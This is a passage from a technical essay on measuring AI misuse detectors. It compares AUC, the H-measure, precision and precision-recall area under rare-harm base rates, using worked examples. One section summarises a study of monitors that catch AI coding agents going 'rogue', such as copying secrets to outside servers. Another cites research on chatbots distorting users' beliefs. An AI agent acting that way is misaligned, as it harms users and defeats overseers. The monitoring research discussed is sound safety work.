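Detector C is the best of the three when the classes are equal, because it catches all harm, though it also flags 8% of harmless cases. When harm is rare, those false alarms far outnumber the harmful cases it catches. Detector B can still flag 60% of the harm with no false alarms, so its H stays the same. AUC doesn't reflect these effects of the base rate.

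However, detector A's near-zero score depends heavily on the wide default distribution of ratios. If we instead treat a miss as exactly 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, detector A removes 28% of the loss from flagging nothing. The H-measure uses an explicit assumption about how bad misses are relative to false alarms and applies it to every detector, but someone still has to check that the assumption suits the problem.

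### Setting thresholds by the share flagged

The main reply to Hand came from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept his algebra but think it is too optimistic to assume, as he does, that the detector's users always find the best threshold for the given costs. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data.

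Suppose instead that the user sorts cases by score and flags a certain share from the top. If we know nothing about the share, we can treat all values from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This is equivalent to using the score of a random case from all traffic as the threshold. The thresholds then have the same distribution as in Hand's derivation, but they no longer depend on the costs, so we can use one distribution of costs for every detector. Flach and colleagues make all values of c equally likely and find that the expected loss is still a linear function of AUC, so Hand's objection no longer applies on this reading.

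In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (2012), Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri turned this reply into a general theory. They argue that a set of scores has no expected loss until someone specifies how to turn them into decisions. Their opening example compares a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on the same data, with all cost shares equally likely.

| How the user sets the threshold | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
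|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the score equal to the cost share | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share flagged equals the cost share | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| At the best threshold for each cost | 0.095 | 0.209 |

Naive Bayes has the higher AUC, 0.791 compared with 0.671. It is the better model in the last two rows, where the user relies on its ranking, and the worse one in the first two, where the user treats its badly calibrated scores as accurate. So even on the same data, the model with the higher AUC is the better choice only for some ways of setting the threshold.

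### Average accuracy when any share is equally likely

The formula behind the reply is short enough to derive here. Pick a random case from traffic with base rate p and set the threshold at its score. As in the previous section, thresholds drawn from harmful cases have an average sensitivity of ½ and an average specificity of AUC, and thresholds drawn from harmless cases have the reverse. The random case is harmful with probability p, so:

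average sensitivity = p/2 + (1 − p) AUC

average specificity = p AUC + (1 − p)/2

Accuracy weights sensitivity by p and specificity by 1 − p, so:

average accuracy = p²/2 + (1 − p)²/2 + 2p(1 − p) AUC = ½ + p(1 − p)(2 AUC − 1)

When half of the cases are harmful, this is AUC/2 + ¼, the same as average balanced accuracy. At lower base rates it falls towards ½, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks.

| Base rate | Random scores | Detector A | Perfect detector |
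|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.7107 | 0.7500 |
| 1/10 | 0.5 | 0.5758 | 0.5900 |
| 1/100 | 0.5 | 0.5083 | 0.5099 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5008 | 0.5010 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5001 | 0.5001 |

At a base rate of one in 10,000, when the share of traffic to flag is chosen at random, detector A and a perfect detector are both right 50.01% of the time, to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point. This policy flags half of all traffic on average, and almost all of that traffic is harmless, so about half of the decisions are wrong however well the detector ranks the cases. AUC still puts detectors in the right order, but a perfect detector is only a hundredth of a percentage point more accurate than a random one.

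The base rate affects how often a detector is right on actual traffic, taking one threshold at a time, although it does not affect balanced average accuracy. When harm is rare, the detector's accuracy on actual traffic hardly depends on AUC.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also study a user who knows the costs of a miss and a false alarm, and flags a share of cases equal to the miss's share of their total. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this user flags 90% of cases. The expected loss falls by ⅙, to ⅓ − p(1 − p)(2 AUC − 1), and is again linear in AUC. But when harm is rare, this policy is far worse than flagging nothing. At a base rate of one in 10,000, detector A has a loss of about 0.333 on the same scale, while flagging nothing has a loss of 0.0001. A second version of the rule combines the base rate with the cost share, so that the user flags fewer cases when harm is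 rare. But it treats all values of the combined quantity as equally likely, which again gives rare harm very little weight.

### Hand's answer

Hand mentioned the flagged-share reading in his 2009 paper, as a variant that arises in screening. He took it up properly in Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*. They drop costs from the argument and average plain accuracy over thresholds drawn from all the scores. They arrive at the same formula as the other side but disagree about what it means.

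Hand and Anagnostopoulos argue that a decision about one case should normally depend on how likely that case is to be harmful. A team that would flag anything with at least a 90% chance of being harmful should do so whichever detector gives that estimate. A threshold drawn from the detector's own scores breaks this rule, because detectors with different scores will tend to have cases flagged at different probabilities of harm.

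They concede that the rule has exceptions. A bank's fraud team may have the staff to investigate only a fixed share of transactions. Whether it investigates a given transaction then depends on how suspicious the others are, and it makes sense for the cut-off probability to vary between detectors. They accept that AUC is coherent in that setting, but say that assuming every share is equally likely is "seldom if ever appropriate". They add that a team that knows its share does not need an average, because it can count the errors at that share.

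There isn't much dispute about the first of these. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that a complete lack of information about the conditions of use "will hardly ever be the case", and they study it because the result is instructive. The reply does answer the charge of incoherence, because there is a way of using detectors under which AUC measures them all by the same standard, but it doesn't show that anyone uses detectors that way.

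The H-measure has been criticized in turn. Flach and colleagues point out that it is close to an older quantity, the area under the cost curve. A cost curve plots the lowest achievable loss against a combination of cost and base rate. The H-measure differs in using Beta(2,2) weights and in keeping the base rate separate. Flach and colleagues find the Beta weights no less arbitrary than flat ones. That seems a fair criticism of the default weights, but it has less force against a researcher who follows Hand's first recommendation and chooses the weights to fit the problem.

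### Base rates drawn from the detector's own scores

Flores and colleagues also express AUC as an average accuracy, but with varying base rates. They reweight the test set so that the two classes have equal weight, and assume that the scores are calibrated on this balanced set. They then draw a case at random from it, call its score t, and consider traffic with a base rate of 1 − t, using the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on that traffic. They average the resulting accuracy over many draws.

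The best threshold turns out to be t itself. A case with a balanced score of s has odds of harm of s/(1 − s) on the balanced set. Moving to a base rate of 1 − t multiplies those odds by (1 − t)/t. The new odds are at least even exactly when s is at least t. So for each draw:

accuracy = (1 − t) × sensitivity at t + t × specificity at t

On the balanced set, the density of all scores is g = (f₊ + f₋)/2, and calibration means that t × g = f₊/2 and (1 − t) × g = f₋/2. Averaging over draws then gives:

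average accuracy = ½ ∫ sensitivity × f₋ dt + ½ ∫ specificity × f₊ dt = ½ AUC + ½ AUC = AUC

The two integrals are the same two averages that make up balanced average accuracy, but here each draw takes its sensitivity and specificity from a single threshold, and the weights come from the changing base rate. So in one sense, detector A is right 92% of the time on average.

The formula in Flores and colleagues' paper has an extra factor of ½, which makes AUC half the average accuracy. This can't be right on a scale from 0 to 1, because a perfect detector has an accuracy of 1 at every base rate and an AUC of 1. The proof in their appendix omits a factor of 4 when it reweights pairs of cases to equal classes, and a factor of ½ when it moves from equal classes to the new base rate. Restoring both gives the result above. The theorem also assumes calibration on the original test set, but the proof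 requires it on the balanced one.

Flores and colleagues stress that the weakness of this reading is its base rates, which come from the detector's scores and are unrelated to the traffic it will meet. For detector A, only 5% of the draws give a base rate below one in 100, and only 0.4% give one below one in 1,000. Half of them give a base rate above one half, so the average includes much hypothetical traffic in which most messages are harmful.

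Many of the drawn base rates are also easy. Always guessing the more common class, without a detector, would be right 84% of the time over detector A's base rates, which makes 92% less impressive. The base rates get easier as the detector improves. A perfect detector's balanced scores are all 0 or 1, so the base rates drawn from them are all 1 or 0, and guessing the more common class is never wrong. Random scores always give a base rate of one half, which is the hardest.

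This is Hand's objection with base rates in place of costs, and the mathematics is the same. When the two classes are equally common, his loss at a false-alarm share of c is half the error rate at a base rate of 1 − c.

### Net benefit

Flores and colleagues want a measure for which the user states both the costs and the range of base rates. They build it on net benefit, which comes from decision curve analysis, a method that Vickers and Elkin published for medical tests in 2006. Net benefit counts the harmful cases that a detector catches and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them into the same unit:

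net benefit = (true positives − r × false positives) / all cases

Here r is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, or c/(1 − c). Flores and colleagues use a variant that gives credit for true negatives instead of subtracting false positives. At a given base rate and cost ratio, the two versions differ by the same amount for every detector. In one of their medical examples, syphilis, they assume a missed infection is 30 times as costly as unnecessary treatment.

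In a million messages of which 100 are harmful, detector A with a threshold of 3 catches about 16 of the harmful ones and raises about 1,350 false alarms. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the false alarms cancel out the benefit of 45 catches, so the net benefit is negative and the developer would do better to switch the detector off. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, they cancel out the benefit of only 1.35 catches, and the detector is worth running. The net benefit is zero when a miss is about 85 times as bad as a false alarm.

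Net benefit thus shows directly whether this detector is worth using at this threshold, but computing it requires a single cost ratio and a single base rate. A developer who is sure of neither could compute it for several values. Flores and colleagues take the costs as given and average over base rates.

### The bounded log score

To use the bounded log score, the user chooses a lowest base rate, a highest base rate and a cost ratio. The score is the average net benefit over that range, assuming that the detector adjusts its threshold to each base rate. The average weights all log odds in the range equally, so if the range runs from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight falls on base rates below one in 1,000.

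The average has a simple formula because of how each case behaves as the base rate changes. Suppose that the errors are equally costly, so that net benefit in their version is just accuracy. A harmful case with a balanced score of s gets a flag whenever the base rate is at least 1 − s, so the detector is right about it from 1 − s up to b. It is right about a harmless case with the same score from a up to 1 − s. Adding up these stretches, with each class weighted by its share at each base rate, gives every case a value:

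harmful case: ln s − ln(1 − b)

harmless case: ln(1 − s) − ln a

Any s outside the range from 1 − b to 1 − a is first set to the nearer limit. The average accuracy is twice the mean of these values over the balanced set, divided by the distance between a and b in log odds. Apart from the limits, ln s and ln(1 − s) are the terms of the ordinary log score, or cross-entropy, that developers use to train many detectors. This score corresponds to an unlimited range of base rates, which is too wide to be useful.

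Unequal costs shift the scores before the same calculation. (The general formula in the paper is too large by a factor of 2. With equal costs it would give a perfect detector an average accuracy of 2. The slip doesn't affect comparisons between detectors at the same cost ratio.)

Unlike AUC, the bounded log score penalises a detector for scores that are badly calibrated in the range that matters. Flores and colleagues illustrate this with predictions of which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. In a public sample, the predictions had a higher AUC and a higher accuracy for African American patients than for white patients, but a worse bounded log score. They ranked African American patients better but were much less well calibrated for them. Flores and colleagues say the sample was too small to establish that the gap was real, but the example shows how AUC can miss a fault that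 would affect decisions.

The range of base rates needs to be chosen carefully because net benefit rises with the number of harmful cases caught, and there are more to catch when the base rate is high. For a perfect detector and a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about nine tenths of the gain over flagging nothing comes from base rates above one in 1,000. A developer who raises the upper limit just to be safe would be grading the detector mostly on traffic it may never receive. The method also depends on whether the detector can adjust its scores when the base rate changes.

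### What a misuse team can know

A misuse team probably knows what share of messages it will flag. If reviewers can read 1,000 of the ten million messages that arrive each day, the share is 0.01%. The team might double it by hiring more people, but it won't flag 60% of traffic. A first detector that passes cases to a second one requiring more compute can flag a larger share, perhaps several percent, but this is still far from an even spread between 0 and 100%. The fixed capacity supports one of Flach and colleagues' points, that real teams often set thresholds by share and have good reason to. It also supports Hand and Anagnostopoulos, because such a team can count what the detector catches within its capacity.

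When a flag triggers an automatic refusal, reviewers' time doesn't limit the share the detector can flag. The developer has to weigh refusing legitimate users against missing harmful use, which is the problem of misclassification costs that Hand describes.

In card fraud, the example Hand and Anagnostopoulos use, a false alarm leads to a phone call and a little overhead, while a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars. The bank can look up both figures. A developer of language models can probably estimate the cost of a false alarm in the same way, from reviewers' time or from users who leave after a wrongful refusal. A miss is much harder to price. It may involve an insult or help with a weapon, so a single cost ratio for all misuse would mean little. The developer may also be tempted to set the cost of a miss too low, because most of the damage falls on other people.

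A rough estimate of the ratio is still usable. Hand and Anagnostopoulos suggest asking an expert for a best guess, placing the peak of the cost distribution there, and making the distribution narrower the more confident the expert is. For misuse, a team could do this separately for each kind of harm and report results at several ratios, which would show whether the choice of detector depends on a figure nobody can justify.

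Any threshold implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false alarm is, even if the team never states one. At detector A's threshold of 3, with one harmful case in 10,000, a message that just reaches the threshold has about a one in 184 chance of being harmful. That threshold is the best choice only if a miss is about 183 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that thinks 183 is too low for weapons and too high for insults has a reason to use different thresholds for the two.

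## The view that rare harm calls for measures of alert quality

With a threshold of 3 and one harmful message in 10,000, detector A's precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is about one in 86. A reviewer therefore opens about 85 harmless flagged messages for each harmful one. Nobody could work this out from an AUC of 0.92 alone, so many researchers who work on rare events prefer to judge a detector by the quality of its alerts.

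### How precision depends on the base rate

Write p for the base rate. As a share of all traffic, the detector correctly flags p × sensitivity and wrongly flags (1 − p) × false positive rate. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate]

It's easier to see what drives this if we divide the correct flags by the wrong ones instead:

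odds that an alert is right = (sensitivity / false positive rate) × p / (1 − p)

Statisticians call the ratio in brackets the likelihood ratio. It depends on the detector and its threshold. It equals the slope of the line from the bottom left corner of the ROC plot to the operating point. The other factor, the prior odds, depends only on the traffic.

Half of all alerts are right when the two factors multiply to 1. At a base rate of one in 10,000 the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the likelihood ratio has to reach 9,999. Even a detector that catches every harmful case needs a false positive rate of about 0.01% to get there. Detector A does much worse:

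| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Precision, half of cases harmful | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 37 | 97% | 27% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 138 | 99% | 58% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 428 | 99.8% | 81% | 30% | 4.1% |

The detector treats each kind of case the same way at every base rate, so its AUC stays at 0.921. But the share of alerts that are correct falls from nearly all on a balanced test set to almost none when one case in 10,000 is misuse.

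Detector A can get half of its alerts right even when only one case in 10,000 is harmful, but this requires a threshold of about 5.4, where it catches one in 2,900 harmful cases. Precision therefore means little without the sensitivity at the same threshold. Detector B can get every alert right and still catch 60% of harmful cases, while detector C never gets more than about one alert in 800 right.

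In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) makes the same argument about the tools US courts use before trial to predict whether a defendant will be violent if released. In most places, police rearrest 2% to 5% of defendants for a violent offence. At a rate of 3%, a "high-risk" label is right half the time only if the likelihood ratio is at least 32, and Pollanen puts current tools at roughly 2 to 6. At a rate of 1%, the ratio has to be 99. Many kinds of AI misuse probably have rates ten to a hundred times lower than 1%.

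Pollanen also proves that recalibration can't close the gap. Rescaling the scores keeps the cases in the same order, so every threshold on the new scale flags the same cases as some threshold on the old one. If detector A were well calibrated, its scores would correctly show that nearly all its alerts are false, which is useful to know but doesn't make the alerts any better.

Low precision isn't always a reason to switch a detector off. Detector A raises 85 false alarms per catch, so its net benefit was zero when a miss counted as 85 times as bad as a false alarm, because the harm caught then balanced the false alarms. A team can therefore use precision to work out how bad a miss has to be, relative to a false alarm, before the alerts are worth having.

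### The base-rate fallacy

Stefan Axelsson brought the argument to computer security, first presenting it in 1999. His paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber sick people who do by about a hundred to one. Most people guess far higher because they tend to ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

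Axelsson then imagines a small computer network with a few dozen users. It produces a million log entries a day, with perhaps two attempted intrusions that each affect about ten entries. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of two in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are correct. With a more realistic sensitivity of 0.7, 58% are still correct. But at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, which sounds very good, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is about 2%.

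Here, the false alarm rate affects precision much more than sensitivity does. Cutting sensitivity from 1 to 0.7 lowers precision by about eight percentage points, while raising the false alarm rate a hundredfold removes nearly all of it. Axelsson concludes that we should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions we expect to find. The false alarm rate is instead calculated by dividing them by the number of harmless events, which is so large that almost any number of false alarms looks small beside it.

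Axelsson also thinks that a security officer would soon learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false, even if there were few enough to check them all. He relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because he had no experiments on intrusion detection. Those studies suggested to him that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. One half is therefore a rough guide for a human reviewer and has no special meaning for an automatic system.

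Axelsson found that several detectors of his day had published false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than he thought acceptable, while a few came close to his target. To show the results on ROC plots, he had to cut off the horizontal axis at 5% for the weaker group and at 0.01% for the stronger one. The operating points a security officer could use all lay in a narrow strip of the plot that contributes almost nothing to the area under the full curve.

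### Published base rates

Axelsson had to assume his base rate. AI developers have since published some real ones, though they count different things.

OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of messages given earlier for suicide is broader because it also includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. The categories overlap, so we can't add them up. They all cover people who may need help, most of whom aren't misusing anything.

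Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the AI leads users to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. They mostly counted this potential rather than actual disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Severe potential of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The most common kind, severe potential for a distorted view of reality, occurred in roughly one in 1,300 during a week of December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*. About one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, which isn't a harm in itself but may make disempowerment more likely.

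The last column of this table gives the likelihood ratio a detector would need for half of its alerts to be right. It includes one of the figures Markov and colleagues published in 2022.

| What the figure counts | Share | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude conversations with a severely vulnerable user | 1 in 300 | 299 |
| ChatGPT users in a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 666 |
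| Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,299 |
| ChatGPT users in a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 1,428 |
| ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thinking | 0.05% | 1,999 |
| Prompts to OpenAI's models with hateful threats | 0.017% | 5,881 |
| ChatGPT messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 9,999 |

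None of these figures covers attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks, which I would expect to be rarer still in ordinary traffic.

The false positive rate has to be in the same unit as the base rate. Reviewing users instead of messages makes the base rate for psychosis or mania seven times as high, but it also raises the false positive rate, because a harmless user has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of the harmless users who send 50 messages in a week.

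Counting these cases also required detecting them, and detectors make mistakes. If an automated rater wrongly marked one in 1,300 harmless conversations as harmful, it would report a rate of one in 1,300 even if no harmful conversations existed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably, and that useful sensitivity requires accepting some false positives. These base rates are probably good enough to tell one in 100 from one in 10,000, but I wouldn't rely on them for much finer distinctions.

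### A detector of rogue agents

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) report precision at a stated base rate, which is unusual. They tested detectors on records of 108 runs in which an AI coding agent went "rogue" partway through a task, for instance by copying secrets to an outside server, and 108 clean runs of the same tasks. Their best detector uses a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge each step before the agent takes it. It flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones. Another detector, StaticGuard, which looks for 847 text patterns linked to security problems, flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs but also 77.8% of the clean ones.

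Felicia and colleagues then projected precision to a base rate of 8.1%. The language model's projected precision is 0.60 and StaticGuard's is 0.089. The next table repeats their calculation for two other base rates and adds the remaining detectors, a set of behavioural rules called ConstraintGuard and a combination called HybridGuard.

| Detector | Likelihood ratio | Precision, half of runs rogue | 8.1% rogue | 1 in 1,000 rogue |
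|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 17 | 94% | 60% | 1.7% |
| HybridGuard | 1.7 | 63% | 13% | 0.17% |
| StaticGuard | 1.1 | 53% | 8.9% | 0.11% |
| ConstraintGuard | 0.96 | 49% | 7.8% | 0.10% |

An alert from StaticGuard hardly changes the odds that a run is rogue, and one from ConstraintGuard slightly lowers them. The language model is far better, but if one run in 1,000 were rogue, it would still raise nearly 60 false alarms for each correct one.

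Felicia and colleagues set the 8.1% base rate when they chose how many clean runs to put in their larger test set. The real rate is probably well below that, because their paper explains that its runs had to be artificial partly because real rogue events are too rare for statistics. A base rate that is too high makes precision look better than it would be in practice. They call 8.1% conservative because ToolEmu and AgentHarm, two other agent safety tests, report failure rates of 23.9% and above, but those tests deliberately confront agents with risky situations or harmful requests.

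Precision can also overstate how good the alerts are, because it counts any alert on a rogue run as correct, whatever set it off. In the rogue runs that StaticGuard flagged, only 23% of the alerts came within three steps after the agent first misbehaved, about what random timing would give. The language model's share was 89%. Most of StaticGuard's other alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. If we count only alerts within those three steps as correct, precision at the 8.1% base rate falls from 60% to 53% for the language model, and from 8.9% to 2% for StaticGuard.

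### Alerts that lead to a second check

The discussion so far has assumed that each alert creates work for a person. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at this first stage takes some computing time, and the user need not notice it.

At a false positive rate of 1%, detector A raises the odds of harm from 1:9,999 in all traffic to about 1:269 in the messages it flags. Harm is then 37 times as common in the traffic that reaches the next detector, which needs a likelihood ratio of 269 for half of its own alerts to be right. We have to measure that ratio on the messages that detector A flagged. A crime novel that one detector wrongly flags is more likely than an average message to be flagged by another, so multiplying ratios from two separate tests would usually overstate the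 combined ratio.

Security researchers have proposed similar workarounds. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* acknowledges that even a good detector's signal may be more likely to come from an ordinary user than from a hacker. Acting on every signal is then expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. The low base rate remains a problem when a single alert directly triggers an action, such as a refusal or a ban.

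### The precision-recall curve

Precision, like sensitivity, depends on the threshold. Researchers who want a summary over all thresholds often use the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (another name for sensitivity). The area under this curve is called AUPRC or average precision. To compute it, we set the threshold at each harmful case's score in turn and average the precision.

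In the earlier toy set, the harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and the harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.9, the detector flags one harmful case and nothing else, so precision is 1. At 0.6 it flags three cases, two of them harmful, so precision is 2/3. The area under the precision-recall curve is the mean of these two values, 0.83. If each harmless case is replaced with a thousand copies, precision at 0.9 is still 1, but precision at 0.6 drops to 2 in 1,002. The area then falls to 0.50, while the AUC stays at 7/8.

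A random detector flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rate, so its precision equals the base rate at every threshold. The area under its precision-recall curve therefore equals the base rate too, as Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013) show in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*. Its AUC is 0.5 whatever the base rate. A precision-recall area of 0.3 is excellent if one case in 10,000 is harmful, but worse than guessing if half are. Readers need each test set's base rate to compare two precision-recall areas.

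For detectors A, B and C, the areas are:

| Detector | AUC | Area, half of cases harmful | Area, 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| A | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.0006 |

Detector A's two values are both 0.92 by coincidence. At the low base rate, the three detectors' areas differ by factors of up to a thousand. Detector C, which had the best balanced accuracy, comes last because its highest scores all go to harmless cases.

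Su and colleagues explain this emphasis on the highest scores with a simplified test. Harmful cases make up a constant share β of its top-ranked group and a smaller constant share of everything below. If we rescale both areas so that random scores get 0 and perfect ones get 1, the precision-recall area is approximately β times the AUC. Suppose 1% of cases are harmful. One test has a top group of 1% of cases, half of them harmful. Another has a top group of 10% of cases, 5.9% of them harmful. Both have an AUC of about 0.75, because the second test's top group has a lower share of harmful cases but contains slightly more of them in total. Their precision-recall areas are about 0.26 and 0.04. A team that can review only the top 1% would want the first test.

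### Adjusting to a reference base rate

A moving floor is awkward for anyone who wants to follow a detector over time. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, describe a fraud detector whose precision-recall area fell during a period when fraud itself became rarer. The area alone couldn't tell them whether the detector had got worse. Their solution is to choose a reference base rate p₀ and reweight the false positives to match it:

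adjusted precision = TP / (TP + k × FP), where k = p(1 − p₀) / [p₀(1 − p)]

This gives the precision that the same sensitivity and false positive rate would produce at p₀. The count table in the first section had 80 true positives, 90 false positives and a base rate of 0.1, so its precision was 0.47. If p₀ is 0.001, k is 111 and the adjusted precision is 80 / (80 + 9,990), or 0.008. Averaging adjusted precision over thresholds, as before, gives an adjusted area.

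People had previously done this by discarding cases at random until the test set had the desired mix, then repeating the process many times and averaging the results. Siblini and colleagues compared the two methods on credit card data with a fraud rate of 0.17%, and the formula gave nearly the same values without random sampling. In simulated data, the ordinary area fell steeply as the base rate dropped from one half to one in 1,000, while the adjusted area stayed almost flat.

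Abbasi and colleagues also use this correction to report on detectors of hijacked agents at low attack rates, where a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 0.076. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies it to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold.

The choice of p₀ can change which detector ranks highest. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of more than 600 datasets. Most of the datasets had fairly balanced classes, and on those the measures largely agreed. They often disagreed on the four datasets with a base rate below 1%. With p₀ set to one half, the adjusted area ranked the models more like AUC than like the ordinary precision-recall area, because the reweighting reduced the penalty for false positives. People wanted the measure for that penalty, so one half is a poor choice even though it is a convenient round value. For a detector about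 to go into use, Siblini and colleagues suggest setting p₀ to the lowest base rate the team expects to meet.

The formula changes only the proportions of the two classes and assumes that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same as in the test.

### Whether rarity is a reason to prefer this area

Siblini and colleagues assume that precision-based measures suit rare classes better than AUC does. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) think this widespread belief is wrong. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that state it. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. The source most often cited for this belief argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative for rare classes, which is a claim about the curve, not its area.

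Their main argument is mathematical. Draw thresholds from the scores of the harmful cases. Then:

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (false positive rate / share flagged)

The value of p is fixed for a given test set, so only the division by the share flagged can make the two measures rank detectors differently. Dividing by that share gives more weight to false positives at strict thresholds, where the share is small.

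For example, a detector might rank four cases, from highest score to lowest, as harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful. The AUC is 0.25 and the precision-recall area is 0.5. Swapping the top two cases corrects one error, as does swapping the bottom two, and either swap raises the AUC to 0.5. The precision-recall area rises more when the correction is at the top, to 0.75 compared with 0.58 for the one at the bottom.

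McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUC and the precision-recall area should depend on the detector's purpose, not on the base rate. If a chemist can afford to test only the most promising molecules, errors among the highest scores matter most, so the precision-recall area fits. If a doctor is screening for cancer and must miss as few cases as possible, the errors that matter are low scores for sick patients, so they recommend AUC. They also recommend it when nobody knows yet how people will use the detector. Some complain that AUC looks misleadingly high for rare classes, but they reply that the level of a measure is irrelevant when we only want to know which of two models is better. That seems right for choosing between models, but a team deciding whether to deploy one at all needs a number it can interpret.

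They also object to precision-recall area on grounds of fairness. In a simulation with two groups, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. Choosing improvements by precision-recall area helped the 5% group most, and in one version it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Choosing by AUC helped both groups. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the bias grew as the base rates moved apart. A misuse detector that covers several harms could have the same problem. If a developer tunes it on the precision-recall area for all harms pooled together, the improvements will tend to favor the more common harms, though the rarest may be the most serious. Computing a separate area for each kind of harm would avoid this.

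I think McDermott and colleagues are right that imbalance alone doesn't determine which measure to use, but their cancer example gives the base rate too small a role. They expect low thresholds wherever misses are much worse than false alarms, regardless of imbalance, but the best threshold also depends on the base rate. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and one case in 10,000 is harmful. Harm is then so rare that the best threshold is the one we would choose with equal classes if a false alarm were ten times as bad as a miss. For detector A this is a high threshold, about 2.15, where it flags 1.6% of harmless cases and catches 44% of harmful ones.

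Neither the AUC nor the precision-recall area mainly measures performance near that threshold. More than 99% of detector A's AUC comes from false positive rates above 1.6%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, nearly three quarters of its precision-recall area comes from false positive rates below 0.1%, where the detector misses at least 86% of the harm.

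## Which thresholds a deployed detector can use

AUC gives every false positive rate from 0 to 1 the same weight, but a team with heavy traffic can't use most of them. At ten million messages a day, a false positive rate of 10% means about a million false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% means about 100,000. If each flag leads to a refusal or a human review, the usable part of the ROC curve may end at a false positive rate of 1%, or even 0.1%.

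The part of the curve at low false positive rates has little effect on AUC. Sensitivity never exceeds 1, so the area up to a false positive rate of β is at most β, the value *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives for a perfect test. The range below 1% therefore adds at most 0.01 to AUC, and the range below 0.1% adds at most 0.001. A detector that catches no misuse until its false positive rate reaches 1% can still have an AUC of 0.99.

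A detector that only passes cases on to another detector can flag a larger share of traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, its first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second. That is a high rate for misuse detection, but it still leaves almost 95% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis unused.

### Two detectors with the same AUC

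Detectors B and C had unusual ROC curves, but scores that follow ordinary bell curves can cause the same problem. Suppose detector D gives harmless cases the same scores as detector A, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for harmful cases have a higher mean, 3.16, and a larger standard deviation, 2. Scores for misuse could easily vary this much, because some people ask outright for what they want and others disguise it.

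A random harmful score minus a random harmless one now has a mean of 3.16 and a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so the AUC is Φ(3.16/√5) ≈ 0.921, the same as detector A's.

| False positive rate | Threshold | Sensitivity, detector A | Sensitivity, detector D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 4% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 51% |
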